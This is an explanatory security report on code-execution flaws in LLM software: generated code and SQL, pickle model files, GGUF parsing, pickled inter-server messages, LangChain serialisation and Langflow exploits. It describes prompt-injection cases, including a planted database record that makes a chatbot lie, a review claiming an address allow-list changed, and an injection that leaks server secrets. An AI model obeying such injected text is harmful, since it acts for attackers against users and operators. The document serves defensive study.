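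NVIDIA tests AI systems before release and describes running `exec` or `eval` on model output without enough isolation as one of the most serious and recurring issues it finds. In a more recent round of assessments, covering six months of work on agents, it again lists tools that allow arbitrary code execution among the common failures.

### Generated database queries

A database query is also a small program, usually in the language SQL. If the manager asks about sales in the north, a model might write:

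```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM sales WHERE region = 'north';
```

The standard defence against SQL injection is a parameterised query, in which the database receives a value, such as a region, separately from the command. This works well when a model supplies only the value, but it can't work in the same way when the model writes the whole statement, because no fixed part is left to protect. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, August 2026) makes this point in its study of older web flaws that attackers can now reach through a prompt.

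Earlier research examined a LangChain chatbot whose database account could read every table and run any type of statement. A visitor could ask in plain English for the contents of the users table, and the model would write the SQL query. An attack could also come from text stored in the database. In one demonstration, a planted record led the chatbot to tell later users that there were no job postings. LangChain's SQLDatabaseChain had a CVE for SQL injection as early as 2023, for a flaw NVIDIA found in the same investigation as the LLMMathChain flaw.

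Some databases have commands that do more than read and change tables, such as SQLite's ATTACH, which opens another database file and creates it if it doesn't exist. Ma and colleagues describe a LlamaIndex flaw, CVE-2024-12911, in which generated SQL could use this command to create files on the server. This can be a step towards code execution, as can a path traversal flaw that lets an attacker write files.

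For predictable questions, the safest design is probably to write the queries in advance and have the model choose one and fill in the values. For open-ended questions, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend a read-only database account, a list of permitted tables and a check on the structure of each query. A read-only account still lets one customer read another's records if a permitted table holds both customers' records, so the account's permissions also need to depend on who is asking.

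Template injection works the same way. In one case the study describes, an application passed the model's reply as a template to Jinja2, a program that fills in templates, which executed the expressions in the reply. If the developer writes the template and inserts the reply as a value, Jinja2 treats the reply as plain text.

### How many flaws need a model?

Ma and colleagues tried to separate these flaws from all the others in AI software. They searched three vulnerability databases for flaws in 230 open-source components covered by the bug-bounty platform huntr, and had 2,888 records after removing duplicates. Five researchers traced how each attack worked and judged 2,772 records to be unrelated to LLMs. Another 75 concerned LLM software, but the attack didn't have to go through a model. For example, a malicious model file can do its damage while loading. That left 41 flaws that an attacker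 can exploit only through a model.

| Category | Flaws | What the application does with the model's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated code or expressions | 20 | Runs it in an evaluator |
| Generated queries | 7 | Sends it to a database |
| Agent or tool actions | 7 | Lets it choose a tool, or a tool's arguments, for a privileged action |
| Rendering | 4 | Displays it as a web page or formatted text without making it safe |
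| Parsing or dispatch | 3 | Acts on it while interpreting its structure |

The 41 flaws are 1.4% of all the records but 35% of the 116 related to LLMs. Wang and colleagues' comparable share was 4.5%. By both counts, flaws of this kind seem to be a small part of the known total. But the counts include only published vulnerabilities in open-source software, and an `eval` in a company's own chatbot will rarely get a CVE.

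Ma and colleagues found that 51.2% of the 41 flaws were rated critical. This is partly a result of the definition, since almost half of them allow code execution, which usually earns a high score. The share is higher than among other vulnerabilities, but it is unclear by how much because the study's abstract and main text give different figures.

### Can AI agents repair them?

Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI coding agents could fix the flaws. They paired each of five agents with each of four models, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for 20 combinations. A repair counted only if the program still built, blocked every variant of the attack in the tests and kept its normal functions. The tests replayed fixed model outputs, which made them repeatable and kept the focus on the application's code.

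On average, the combinations of agent and model repaired 25.8% of the flaws that need a model, compared with about 36.6% of the other LLM-related flaws, though two Python-only agents attempted a smaller set. Correct patches for the flaws that need a model were also longer, with a median of 43 changed lines against 14. The best combination, the agent OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, fixed 22 of the 41 flaws that need a model, or 54%, close to its 56% on the other LLM-related flaws. The gap may therefore depend on the agent's capability, and more recent models would probably do better.

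OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex repaired 15 of the 20 flaws involving generated code, where the dangerous call is usually easy to find. Rendering flaws were much harder to repair, and 15 of the 20 combinations of agent and model fixed none of them. The set included only four rendering flaws, so this result is weak evidence at best.

Depending on the agent, between 27% and 44% of failed repairs left the program working but still open to at least one attack. Another 11% to 25% stopped the attack but broke a legitimate function. In the SQLite case, an agent blocked any query containing a word from a list of dangerous ones, which also blocked harmless queries containing a name such as "attach". LlamaIndex's developers instead used a SQLite feature that blocks the dangerous action however the query is worded and still allows ordinary reads.

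### Why filters and instructions don't hold

A word filter checks how code is written, but the evaluator runs it according to what it means. Programming languages offer many ways to write the same action, so an attacker can get past the filter with any one that its author did not anticipate. Adding words to the list eventually makes the filter reject legitimate requests as well.

PandasAI, a library that answers questions about tables, shows how long fixing such a flaw can take. Someone publicly reported an initial problem in April 2023. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* says that its team reported further problems in June 2024, and the maintainers released mitigations in July. In November, the maintainers confirmed that these stopped the original demonstration. Five days later, NVIDIA sent them a new one that worked despite the mitigations. The underlying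 problem was that PandasAI allowed certain trusted libraries, which had imported others that nobody had vetted. The flaw received its identifier, CVE-2024-12366, in February 2025. The maintainers have since added a check by a language model, which NVIDIA expects attackers to bypass too. They have also added an option to run the code in a container, which isolates it from the rest of the system.

Instructions to the model have a different weakness, because they reach it in the same stream of text as the attacker's words. NVIDIA considers this lack of separation between commands and data the core problem. A rule such as "only write code for maths problems" makes some attacks less likely to work, but the software doesn't enforce it.

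In April 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested such rules with seven models on a ticket-sales chatbot they had built. The chatbot had a tool that fetched web addresses, and the attacks tried to make it fetch internal ones, which is server-side request forgery rather than code execution. Without protective instructions, at least one type of direct attack worked against each model except GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers then added a list of permitted addresses to the prompt and told the model to refuse anything else, which stopped every direct attack on all seven models.

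The protective instructions didn't stop an attack hidden in a customer review. The review claimed that the list of permitted addresses had changed, and Llama 3.3 70B followed it in all ten trials. The other six models never did. Without the instructions, Llama had followed the attack in six trials out of ten, but the researchers also changed the attack's wording, so the increase doesn't show that the instructions made things worse. The ten trials also ran within a single conversation, so they weren't independent.

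These results are some evidence that newer models solve part of the problem. The researchers also found that simple injection phrases from earlier studies no longer worked on the newer models they tested. But they weren't trying to develop new attacks, and ten failed attempts with one attack are weak evidence that the models would resist an attacker who keeps changing the wording. An operator may also switch to a cheaper model later without realising that the old model's refusals were the only protection. The application should check the address itself, in code that runs regardless of what the model writes.

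### When running code is the purpose

Some developers would call running model-written code a feature, since a data-analysis assistant that can't run code is not much use and a coding agent has to run the programs it writes. NVIDIA acknowledges that coding agents in particular execute arbitrary code by design.

The reply holds for those products, but many of the flaws above were in calculators, search filters and parsers, which were never meant to run arbitrary code. For features like these, NVIDIA recommends using the model's output to identify what the user wants, then matching that to a fixed set of permitted functions. The arithmetic-only calculator is a small example of this approach.

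If a product must run generated code, its developers should assume that some of the code will be hostile and limit what it can reach. The risk depends on whose text the model reads and what the code can access. Someone who runs an assistant on their own laptop, with only their own questions in the prompt, gains no new access by making it run a command. The same assistant on a shared server gives every visitor the server's permissions, and an assistant that reads web pages gives whoever wrote them some influence over what it runs.

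Running model-written code can be a feature or a vulnerability, depending on whether the code is isolated. Liu and colleagues found two chains of calls in AutoGPT that led to code execution, but they didn't count them as vulnerabilities because AutoGPT ran the code in a separate container. An earlier flaw, CVE-2023-37273, had allowed code to escape from that container. In a product that runs code by design, this kind of escape is the flaw that needs an urgent patch.

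## Why can loading a model file or receiving a message run code?

Text from a model runs as code only if an application passes it to an evaluator. Loading some file formats can run code without that mistake, because the program reads the file by following instructions in it. A program that opens such a file to get a table of numbers may call a function chosen by whoever made the file. This flaw is called unsafe deserialisation, which means rebuilding program objects from bytes that an attacker could have written.

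### How pickle rebuilds an object

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a small program that runs on a virtual machine inside Python. The machine follows the instructions in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, where the most recent item comes off first (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025, *PickleBall*). The table shows what happens when Python loads a pickled date, 31 March 2026, leaving out a few bookkeeping instructions.

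| Instruction in the file | What Python does |
| --- | --- |
| Two pieces of text | Puts the names "datetime" and "date" on the stack |
| `STACK_GLOBAL` | Takes the two names, imports `date` from the module `datetime` and puts it on the stack |
| Four bytes | Puts the encoded date on the stack |
| `TUPLE1` | Wraps the encoded date as an argument |
| `REDUCE` | Calls `date` with that argument and puts the result on the stack |
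| `STOP` | Returns the finished date to the program |

The file names both the function and its argument, and the standard loader accepts any function that Python can import. An attacker can write a file that names a function for running system commands, and `REDUCE` will call it just as it called `date`. The call happens during loading, so inspecting the finished object cannot prevent it.

Python's developers couldn't remove this instruction without breaking legitimate files that depend on it. A programmer can give a class a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments to call it with when the file is loaded. In an example from Kellas and colleagues, that function reads a model's weights from a separate file.

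It can be hard to tell whether a model file contains pickle data without looking inside it. PyTorch, the main library for building models, packs its pickle data into a ZIP archive with the weights. *DITTO* (2026), a study of model scanning, notes that PyTorch can also find pickle data in a TAR archive. A tool that checks a model therefore has to find the same pickle data that the loader would.

### What safetensors leaves out

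Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022. Its aim, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), was a way to share model weights that couldn't execute arbitrary code. A safetensors file has a short header followed by numbers. The header for a very small model might look like this:

```json
{"layer1.weight": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2, 3], "data_offsets": [0, 24]}}
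```

This describes one table with two rows and three columns. Each number takes four bytes (F32 means 32 bits), so the six numbers fill bytes 0 to 24 of the data that follows. The loader copies those bytes into memory. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function. An attacker can still publish a safetensors model with altered weights that make it give bad answers.

Other formats are harder to classify. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, among those that let an attacker inject code. Kellas and colleagues are less worried about it. They accept that someone could abuse some of its operations in particular settings, but knew of no real attacks. Pickle has a much worse record, and almost all the malicious models researchers have found on Hugging Face use it.

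### PyTorch's restricted loading

Dropping pickle would have broken many existing models, so PyTorch's developers added a restricted mode to `torch.load`, the function that reads a saved model. With the setting `weights_only=True`, PyTorch uses its own version of the pickle machine, which calls only functions and classes on a short approved list.

This mode was optional from 2022. In *BC-Breaking Change*, an announcement on PyTorch's developer forum, mikaylagawarecki said it would become the default from version 2.6. The announcement cited a ByteDance intern who had attacked a large training cluster by planting exploits in checkpoints, the saved states of a training run. It also said that files containing plain weights would load as before, but files containing whole model objects would fail, and users would have to approve some other types themselves. When PyTorch released version 2.6 in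 January 2025, it described the new default as an important security improvement.

The restricted mode itself had a critical flaw, CVE-2025-32434. Ji'an Zhou found that a malicious file could run code even with `weights_only=True`, which PyTorch's security documentation had treated as safe. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) lists every version up to 2.5.1 as affected and 2.6.0 as fixed. The advisory came out on April 18, 2025, 79 days after the 2.6.0 release.

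Another flaw followed in January 2026. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes how the restricted mode failed to check some instructions properly, so a crafted file could corrupt memory and potentially run code. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0. The approved list limits which functions a file can call, but PyTorch still follows a stranger's instructions, and a mistake in handling any of them can create a vulnerability.

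The restriction is still worth having. Kellas and colleagues tested it on 84 malicious models, some real and some made for research, and it blocked all of them. Its main drawback is that it also rejects harmless models. In a sample of 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only in pickle format, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the restricted mode wouldn't load. People had downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

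In a separate test with 252 harmless models, the restricted mode rejected 95, or 37.7%. All 95 came from four of the 16 libraries tested: flair (text), PyAnnote (speech) and two versions of YOLO (image recognition). The developers of flair responded by turning off the restriction in their own loading function, so their users lose the protection without choosing to.

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to reduce this drawback. It analyzes a library's source code to work out which functions that library's models legitimately need, and permits only those. It loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones. The researchers caution that an attacker might combine permitted functions into something harmful, though they knew of no such attack.

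### Code that comes with the model

Some models need program code as well as weights, for example because their design is too new for the loading library to support. Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for downloading and running models, can fetch that code from the model's repository, but only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Setting this option amounts to installing a program from whoever controls the repository, and using safetensors weights doesn't make it any safer.

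PyTorch has a similar feature, torch.hub. Until recently, by default, it downloaded and ran code from an untrusted repository after at most a warning. Version 2.11 asks the user for confirmation first, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *pypi torch 2.11.0*.

In May 2026, GCVE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) described a flaw in Transformers that could run downloaded code even when `trust_remote_code=True` was not set. Many companies forbid that setting and treat the ban as sufficient protection. Most model repositories include a configuration file that gives the model's design and size. Transformers copied every field of this file into an internal object, including fields that only the library should set. One of those fields selected the code for attention, the calculation that relates words to one another. If the field named a repository on the hub, Transformers downloaded the Python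 package stored there and ran it without checking `trust_remote_code` or warning the user.

The CVE record lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. In *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, Pluto Security, which found the flaw, narrows that range by tracing the vulnerable code to version 4.56.0, released in August 2025. It adds that the attack works only if the optional `kernels` package is installed. In either case, upgrading to 5.3.0 or later fixes the flaw.

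Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions before the fix, but only about 1.7 million downloads of the `kernels` package over the same period. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to the scale of the problem. Neither is a count of machines, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. When CISA assessed the flaw on May 26, it recorded no exploitation.

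The severity score is 7.8, which is rated high, although the record's description calls the flaw critical. CVSS gives a lower score when the victim has to open a file than when an attacker can reach the program over a network. Most flaws in model loading work through a file, so a team that patches only flaws scored 9 or above may miss them.

Hugging Face released the fix on March 4, 2026, within ten days of the report. The release notes mentioned it only in passing, and the CVE followed 81 days later. Transformers now rejects two internal fields from a configuration file and requires `trust_remote_code=True` for attention code from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields, because a list of forbidden ones, like a word filter, blocks only what is on it.

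A related flaw became public in June. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) reports that in Transformers 5.2.0, the loading code for an image-matching model called LightGlue let the model's repository override the user's `trust_remote_code` setting.

A repository's popularity is weak evidence that it is safe. Pluto Security describes a malicious repository, disclosed by HiddenLayer in 2026, that became the top trending item on Hugging Face and reached about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. It stole browser data and login keys from anyone who ran its loading script. Attackers may be able to inflate download counts, which makes the counts even less useful as a sign of safety.

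### Templates that run code

A chat model takes its input in a particular layout, with markers showing where the user's turn begins and ends. Publishers include a chat template with the model so that other software can produce this layout. The software fills in the template with an engine, usually Jinja2, which evaluates any expressions the template contains. For example, `{{ 1200 + 950 }}` becomes 2150 in the output.

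Jinja2 expressions can do harmless arithmetic, but they can also access Python objects and their functions. LangChain's developers warn that Jinja2 templates can execute arbitrary Python code, in an advisory reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025). LiteLLM had a template injection flaw, CVE-2024-2952, because the gateway filled in a publisher's chat template without restrictions. The spacy-llm flaw was of the same type.

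The software can't insert a chat template as a plain value, as it can a model's reply, because it needs the text to work as a template. The usual defence is Jinja2's sandboxed mode, which blocks access to the dangerous parts of Python. An operator can also replace the publisher's template with a reviewed one, which is practical because chat templates are normally short enough to read.

### Memory errors in formats that store only data

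GGUF is a format for running models efficiently, often on personal computers, and llama.cpp and Ollama both use it. Like safetensors, it has no instruction for calling a function. Kellas and colleagues know of no dangerous operations in either format. But a program still has to reserve memory according to the sizes in the file's header, and an attacker can falsify them.

Suppose a program stores sizes in a counter that goes up to 255 and then starts again from 0. A file declares 13 entries of 20 bytes each, or 260 bytes in total. The counter shows 4, so the program reserves 4 bytes and then writes 260. The other 256 bytes overwrite whatever was next in memory. Real counters are much larger, but an attacker can choose sizes large enough to overflow them.

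NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* describes this error in llama.cpp's GGUF reader, where a crafted file could make the program write at least 528 bytes past the end of the reserved space. The developers had already fixed a similar bug, CVE-2025-53630, in the same source file but had overlooked some areas. In May 2026, Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) reported several more problems in llama.cpp's GGUF readers, including one where the program set no upper limit on a value in the file.

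Ollama had a related problem with a less serious result. CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) explains that Ollama used the number of entries given in a file's header without checking it against the actual amount of data. Anyone who could upload a model could make the server read past the end of the file's data, save its own memory into a new model and send that model elsewhere. CERT/CC couldn't reach Ollama's developers and knew of no patch on April 22, 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) describes another flaw involving false sizes, which Ollama fixed in version 0.17.1.

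Both Ollama flaws mainly leak server memory, which can contain prompts and provider keys, but CERT/CC doesn't rule out a full takeover of the system. It recommends restricting or switching off model uploads until a patch is available.

Despite these flaws, GGUF is less dangerous than pickle for operators who keep the software up to date. Pickle attacks use the format as its designers intended, and no patch to the standard loader will change that. An attack through GGUF requires a programming error, which developers can fix once someone finds it, and turning a memory error into working code execution usually takes considerable skill.

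### Pickled messages between servers

Large models often run as several processes that constantly exchange messages, sometimes between machines. Pickle is a convenient format for these messages because it can carry almost any Python object. But if a stranger can connect to the receiving process, they can send a message that runs code, just as a malicious model file does, without anyone having to download anything.

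*ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) traces one such flaw through six projects. Researchers at the security company Oligo, where Lumelsky works, first noticed it in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its Llama models. Llama Stack used a messaging library called ZeroMQ, whose `recv_pyobj` function receives a message and unpickles it in one step. The connection had no authentication, so Llama Stack unpickled whatever arrived.

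Oligo then found nearly identical code in other inference software, and in some cases developers had copied whole files. The vulnerable file in SGLang, an inference server, opens with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Modular had borrowed code for its Max Server from both vLLM and SGLang.

| Project | CVE | State of the fix in November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Pickle replaced with JSON |
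| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | A new engine without the flaw became the default |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Messages now need a valid authentication code |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Pickle replaced with msgpack, a data-only format |
| SGLang | None listed | Incomplete |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft research) | None listed | Not fixed |

Meta and Modular removed the code-execution path by replacing pickle with data-only formats. NVIDIA kept pickle and added an HMAC, a short code that the sender computes from the message and a shared secret key. The receiver rejects any message whose code doesn't match. This blocks attackers who don't have the key, but an intruder who takes over one machine in the cluster gets the key and can probably run code on the rest.

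A CVE covers a particular product, so the vLLM advisory did not cover the copied file in SGLang. Severity scores can also mislead. The Hacker News (2025) gives both 6.3 and 9.3 for the Llama Stack flaw, and a team that ranks its patches by severity would treat those scores very differently. Developers who have copied networking code can check it by searching for `recv_pyobj` and other places that unpickle incoming data.

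Lumelsky attributes the copying to a culture that puts performance first and to documentation that rarely warns about functions like this one. That seems fair, since a developer who adapts a fast and widely used component has some reason to assume that others have reviewed it.

### When LangChain misread its own saved data

Loading data that an application saved itself can also be unsafe. For chat histories and logs, LangChain saves objects as dictionaries (lists of named values) instead of using pickle. It adds a reserved key to mark a dictionary that stands for a LangChain object. When it reads the data back, it rebuilds the marked objects and leaves everything else as plain data.

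CVE-2025-68664 was a flaw in LangChain's saving functions. If a dictionary from outside already contained the key that LangChain reserves for marking its own objects, the functions saved it unchanged. LangChain later treated the saved dictionary as one of its own objects when loading it, and built whatever the dictionary described.

In the sales chatbot, the attack could start with a customer's comment that contains a prompt injection. The injection makes the model put the reserved key into the extra fields that accompany its answer. LangChain saves the answer in the chat history and rebuilds the attacker's object the next time it loads the conversation. LangChain's advisory names these response fields as the most common route and lists 12 ways of using the library that were vulnerable.

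The proven damage was theft of secrets. By default, LangChain could fill in a saved object with values from the server's environment variables, where many operators keep provider keys. LangChain built only classes from an approved list, but one of those classes made a network request as soon as the program created it. Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher found the flaw, showed that an attacker could use this request to send such a value to an outside server without seeing the chatbot's replies.

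Code execution was less certain. The approved list included a prompt template class that supports Jinja2, so an attacker's template could run code if the application later filled it in. Cyata suspected a more direct route existed but hadn't found one. The score of 9.3 therefore reflects the stolen secrets more than any confirmed code execution.

LangChain fixed the flaw in December 2025, in versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81 of its `langchain-core` package. The saving functions now wrap any outside dictionary that contains the reserved key, so the loader treats it as data. LangChain also shortened the approved list, stopped reading secrets from the environment by default and blocked Jinja2 templates unless a developer enables them. These further changes limit the damage if someone finds another way to pass off data as an object.

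### Scanning files or changing the format

Hugging Face and several security companies scan model files for malicious content. Most scanners check files against a list of dangerous functions. Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners on the same 84 malicious and 252 benign models that they used to test the restricted loaders.

| Tool | Malicious models missed | Honest models rejected or flagged |
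| --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan (scanner) | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer (scanner) | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

The scanners missed files mainly because their lists of dangerous functions or behaviours were incomplete. ModelScan also missed some harmful content that became visible only during loading. Longer lists would catch these files, but an attacker can test a new file against a public scanner before uploading it. The researchers built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners.

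The exact percentages are weak evidence about current tools, because the test dates from 2025 and used only 84 files, some of them synthetic. The difference between the two approaches should last longer. A scanner lets through malicious files that its list doesn't cover, while a restricted loader with an incomplete list blocks legitimate files, which someone will notice.

Scanning suits a hub that must sort through millions of uploads, and it can help with old files that nobody has converted. It is weak protection on its own, partly because its warnings are hard to act on. When Hugging Face's scanner flagged a popular flair model as suspicious, Kellas and colleagues had to review both the model and the library's source code to find out that it was harmless, which few users would do.

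Changing the format removes the problem for weights, but pickle remains common. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle models in March 2025. Repositories that offered only pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month. Repositories with both pickle and safetensors had another 1.7 billion, though many of those users may have loaded only the safetensors version.

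Pickle is still used mostly because it is convenient. It can save nearly any Python object, including custom model classes that safetensors cannot represent, and PyTorch users are used to it. Converting to safetensors can also cause compatibility problems, and publishers who convert often keep the pickle file for people with older software.

The large LLM developers have mostly switched from pickle to safetensors, which Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 all use. But people who fine-tune these models (train them further for a particular purpose) sometimes publish the result with an additional pickle file containing their training settings. An operator who only wants to run the model doesn't need that file and can leave it out of the download.

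A company that runs well-known LLMs should therefore find a rule against pickle easy to follow. A team that depends on YOLO or PyAnnote would find it harder, and could either convert each model once on an isolated machine or approve the few extra functions that its library needs. Both also have to keep their loading software patched, because the Transformers flaw worked through a configuration file and would have affected a model with safetensors weights too.

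## How do workflow builders and machine-learning servers let strangers run code?

Workflow builders normally run code that arrives over the network, so they give attackers a more direct route than malicious model files, which do nothing until somebody loads them. In Langflow, each block of an application contains Python code that the user can rewrite. For example, anyone who can edit a block that adds up three monthly sales figures can replace the addition with a command that reads the server's files.

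Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, calls this "remote code execution as a feature" and notes that Langflow had no sandbox for the code by design. Anyone with an account therefore had nearly everything an attacker could want. Only the login check kept outsiders away, so a single endpoint without one was enough to let them in.

Langflow also had a setting called auto-login switched on by default. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on this setting (IBM now owns Langflow) explains that anyone who could reach the server could get an administrator's token, valid for 365 days, without a password. Sunkavally believed in April 2025 that most Langflow servers on the internet required a login. On the others, anyone could exploit a flaw that officially required an account.

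### A code check that ran the code

The first Langflow flaw that attackers are known to have used, CVE-2025-3248, was in an endpoint that checked a user's new code for errors before Langflow used it. The endpoint didn't require a login, and it passed parts of the code to Python's `exec` function, which runs text as a program.

The danger wasn't obvious, because Langflow picked out only import lines and function definitions. Defining a function doesn't normally run the code inside it. But Python does evaluate some parts of a definition immediately, such as default values:

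```python
def add_tax(amount, rate=0.19 + 0.01):
    return amount * (1 + rate)
```

Python calculates `0.19 + 0.01` when it reads the definition, even if nothing calls `add_tax`. An attacker could put a harmful expression in the same position.

Sunkavally's employer, the security company Horizon3, reported the flaw on February 22, 2025. Langflow's developers released a fix in version 1.3.0 on March 31, which required a login to reach the endpoint but didn't change the check itself. Operators reading the release notes had little reason to update quickly. Ullrich (2025), in *Exploit Attempts for Recent Langflow AI Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248)*, points out that the notes listed the change among the bug fixes as "auth current user on code validation", with no mention of a major vulnerability.

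The CVE came out on April 7 and a working exploit on April 9. Ullrich's decoy servers received the first request for the vulnerable address on April 10, and many more followed on April 12. CISA added the flaw to its KEV list on May 5, according to *Same Target, Different Playbooks* by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws and keeps its own list of them.

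### A public chatbot that accepted new code

Langflow users can make a workflow public and share a link to it, so customers can use a chatbot without an account. The endpoint behind the link therefore can't require a login. It only needs to load the owner's saved workflow and run it on the visitor's message.

In CVE-2026-33017, the endpoint also accepted a complete workflow from the visitor. This option makes sense in the editor, where a logged-in user may want to try a change before saving it, but the public endpoint had it too. According to the finder's account on HackerNoon, Langflow took the code out of each block and passed it to `exec` while still assembling the workflow, so the attack worked even if the chatbot never produced an answer.

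Requiring a login, as in 2025, would have disabled public chatbots. The advisory, OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), instead recommends removing the option, so that visitors can run only the saved version. An attacker also needed the identifier of a public workflow, which shared links can reveal. If auto-login was on, the attacker could create a public workflow instead.

The finder reported the flaw on February 25, 2026, and the developers merged a fix on March 10. The developers initially closed the advisory without publishing it. The finder had to explain that other projects would get no automatic warning without a public notice and a CVE.

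The next release, 1.8.2, didn't contain the fix, although its release notes, GitHub's advisory database and the US National Vulnerability Database all indicated that it did. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, ran a public demonstration of the attack against 1.8.2, and it still worked. The developers confirmed that the first fixed version would be 1.9.0, which wasn't out on March 26. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates the release of 1.9.0 to April 14.

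Until then, operators could install a nightly build (an automatically built test version), which Engelberg and Ouzan found effective. They could also block access to the endpoint or switch off public workflows. Operators who upgraded to 1.8.2 and relied on the databases remained vulnerable for weeks while attacks were under way.

### How reliable is the 20-hour figure?

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that attackers first tried to exploit the flaw about 20 hours after the advisory was published. Sysdig, a cloud security company, had set up vulnerable Langflow servers as decoys. GitHub's database and OSV's record both show that the advisory was published at 20:05 UTC on March 17, and the first attack reached a decoy at 16:04 the next day. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on March 25, as Paganini (2026) reported a day later in *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited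 Vulnerabilities catalog*. The listing supports the claim that the flaw was exploited, but not the exact number of hours.

The interval depends on the starting date used. HackerNoon dates the advisory to March 16, which would make the interval closer to two days, and the fix had been in the project's code since March 10. Sysdig may also have missed earlier attacks, because it set up the decoys only after the advisory appeared.

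OSV's copy of the advisory, last modified 11 minutes after publication, includes a complete working demonstration of the exploit, although Sysdig says that no public demonstration existed and that attackers built their exploits from the advisory's description. The attackers may have needed only to adapt the demonstration, so the case is good evidence of how fast they use a published exploit but much weaker evidence of how fast they can write one.

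The earliest requests only tested whether a server was vulnerable. Four addresses sent the same test, and Sysdig thinks a single operator was probably behind them. Attackers began stealing secrets almost 25 hours after the advisory. The attacks on the decoys started quickly but came from only six addresses in the first 48 hours.

### From a file name to code execution

CVE-2026-5027 shows how an attacker can get code to run without finding a feature that evaluates code. Langflow's upload endpoint saved a file under the name the sender supplied. This path traversal flaw let an attacker put a file outside the upload folder, perhaps in a folder from which the server runs programs or start-up scripts.

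A safer upload function chooses the name itself:

```python
from pathlib import Path
from uuid import uuid4

UPLOADS = Path("/srv/app/uploads")
ENDINGS = {".csv", ".pdf", ".txt"}

def storage_path(sent_name):
    ending = Path(sent_name).suffix.lower()
    if ending not in ENDINGS:
        raise ValueError("Unsupported file type")
    return UPLOADS / f"{uuid4().hex}{ending}"
```

The function keeps only the extension of the sender's file name, and only if that extension is on a list of three. A file called `north.csv` gets a long random name ending in `.csv`. The application can store the original name in its database and show it to users.

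The security company Tenable reported the flaw in January 2026, and version 1.9.0 fixed it about three months later, in April, although The Stack says the developers took six months to acknowledge the report and release a fix. On June 8, VulnCheck listed the flaw as exploited, but Reiter and colleagues traced a break-in on one of their decoys to May 20. The decoy ran an old version with auto-login on and had been online for eight days. CISA hadn't added the flaw to its catalog by late August.

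Another path traversal flaw, CVE-2026-33497, let attackers only read files but could still lead to a takeover. Through the function that delivers profile pictures, a stranger could read any file that Langflow could open, including the secret key that signs login tokens. A server accepts a token if its signature is valid, so someone with the key may be able to forge a token for an administrator, who can run code in Langflow.

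Version 1.7.1 fixed this flaw. CrowdSec saw 275 addresses trying to exploit it between August 19 and 31, 2026. It advises operators to replace the key after upgrading, because anyone who stole the old key could keep using it.

Attackers can also go through an administrator's browser. CVE-2025-34291 in Langflow was a failure to check which website a request came from. This kind of error may let a hostile page use the visitor's access to a server. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) says the flaw could lead to code execution and full control of the system. Langflow released updates in December 2025. VulnCheck recorded exploitation in January 2026, four months before CISA added the flaw to its catalog on May 21.

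### The code check again

On July 18, 2025, less than four months after the login fix, the Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, reported CVE-2026-0768, another flaw in Langflow's code check. The programme asked for updates in September and October, then published the flaw on January 9, 2026, while it was still unfixed. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) says that a stranger could run code as root, the administrator account, and that the only useful protection was to restrict access to Langflow.

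The flaw affects versions up to 1.4.2, even though an earlier version added the login. Auto-login is the likely explanation. IBM describes the same combination under another number, CVE-2026-9198. An attacker first gets an administrator's token from auto-login, then uses it to submit code to the check. CISA added CVE-2026-9198 to its catalog on August 4, 2026.

Attacks on CVE-2026-0768 began on August 29, according to Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys*. VulnCheck's decoys in the UK recorded more than 360 attempts from about 20 addresses by September 1. No source named a fixed version at that point, although Langflow 1.11.6 and 1.12.0, both released on September 1, made the code check stricter.

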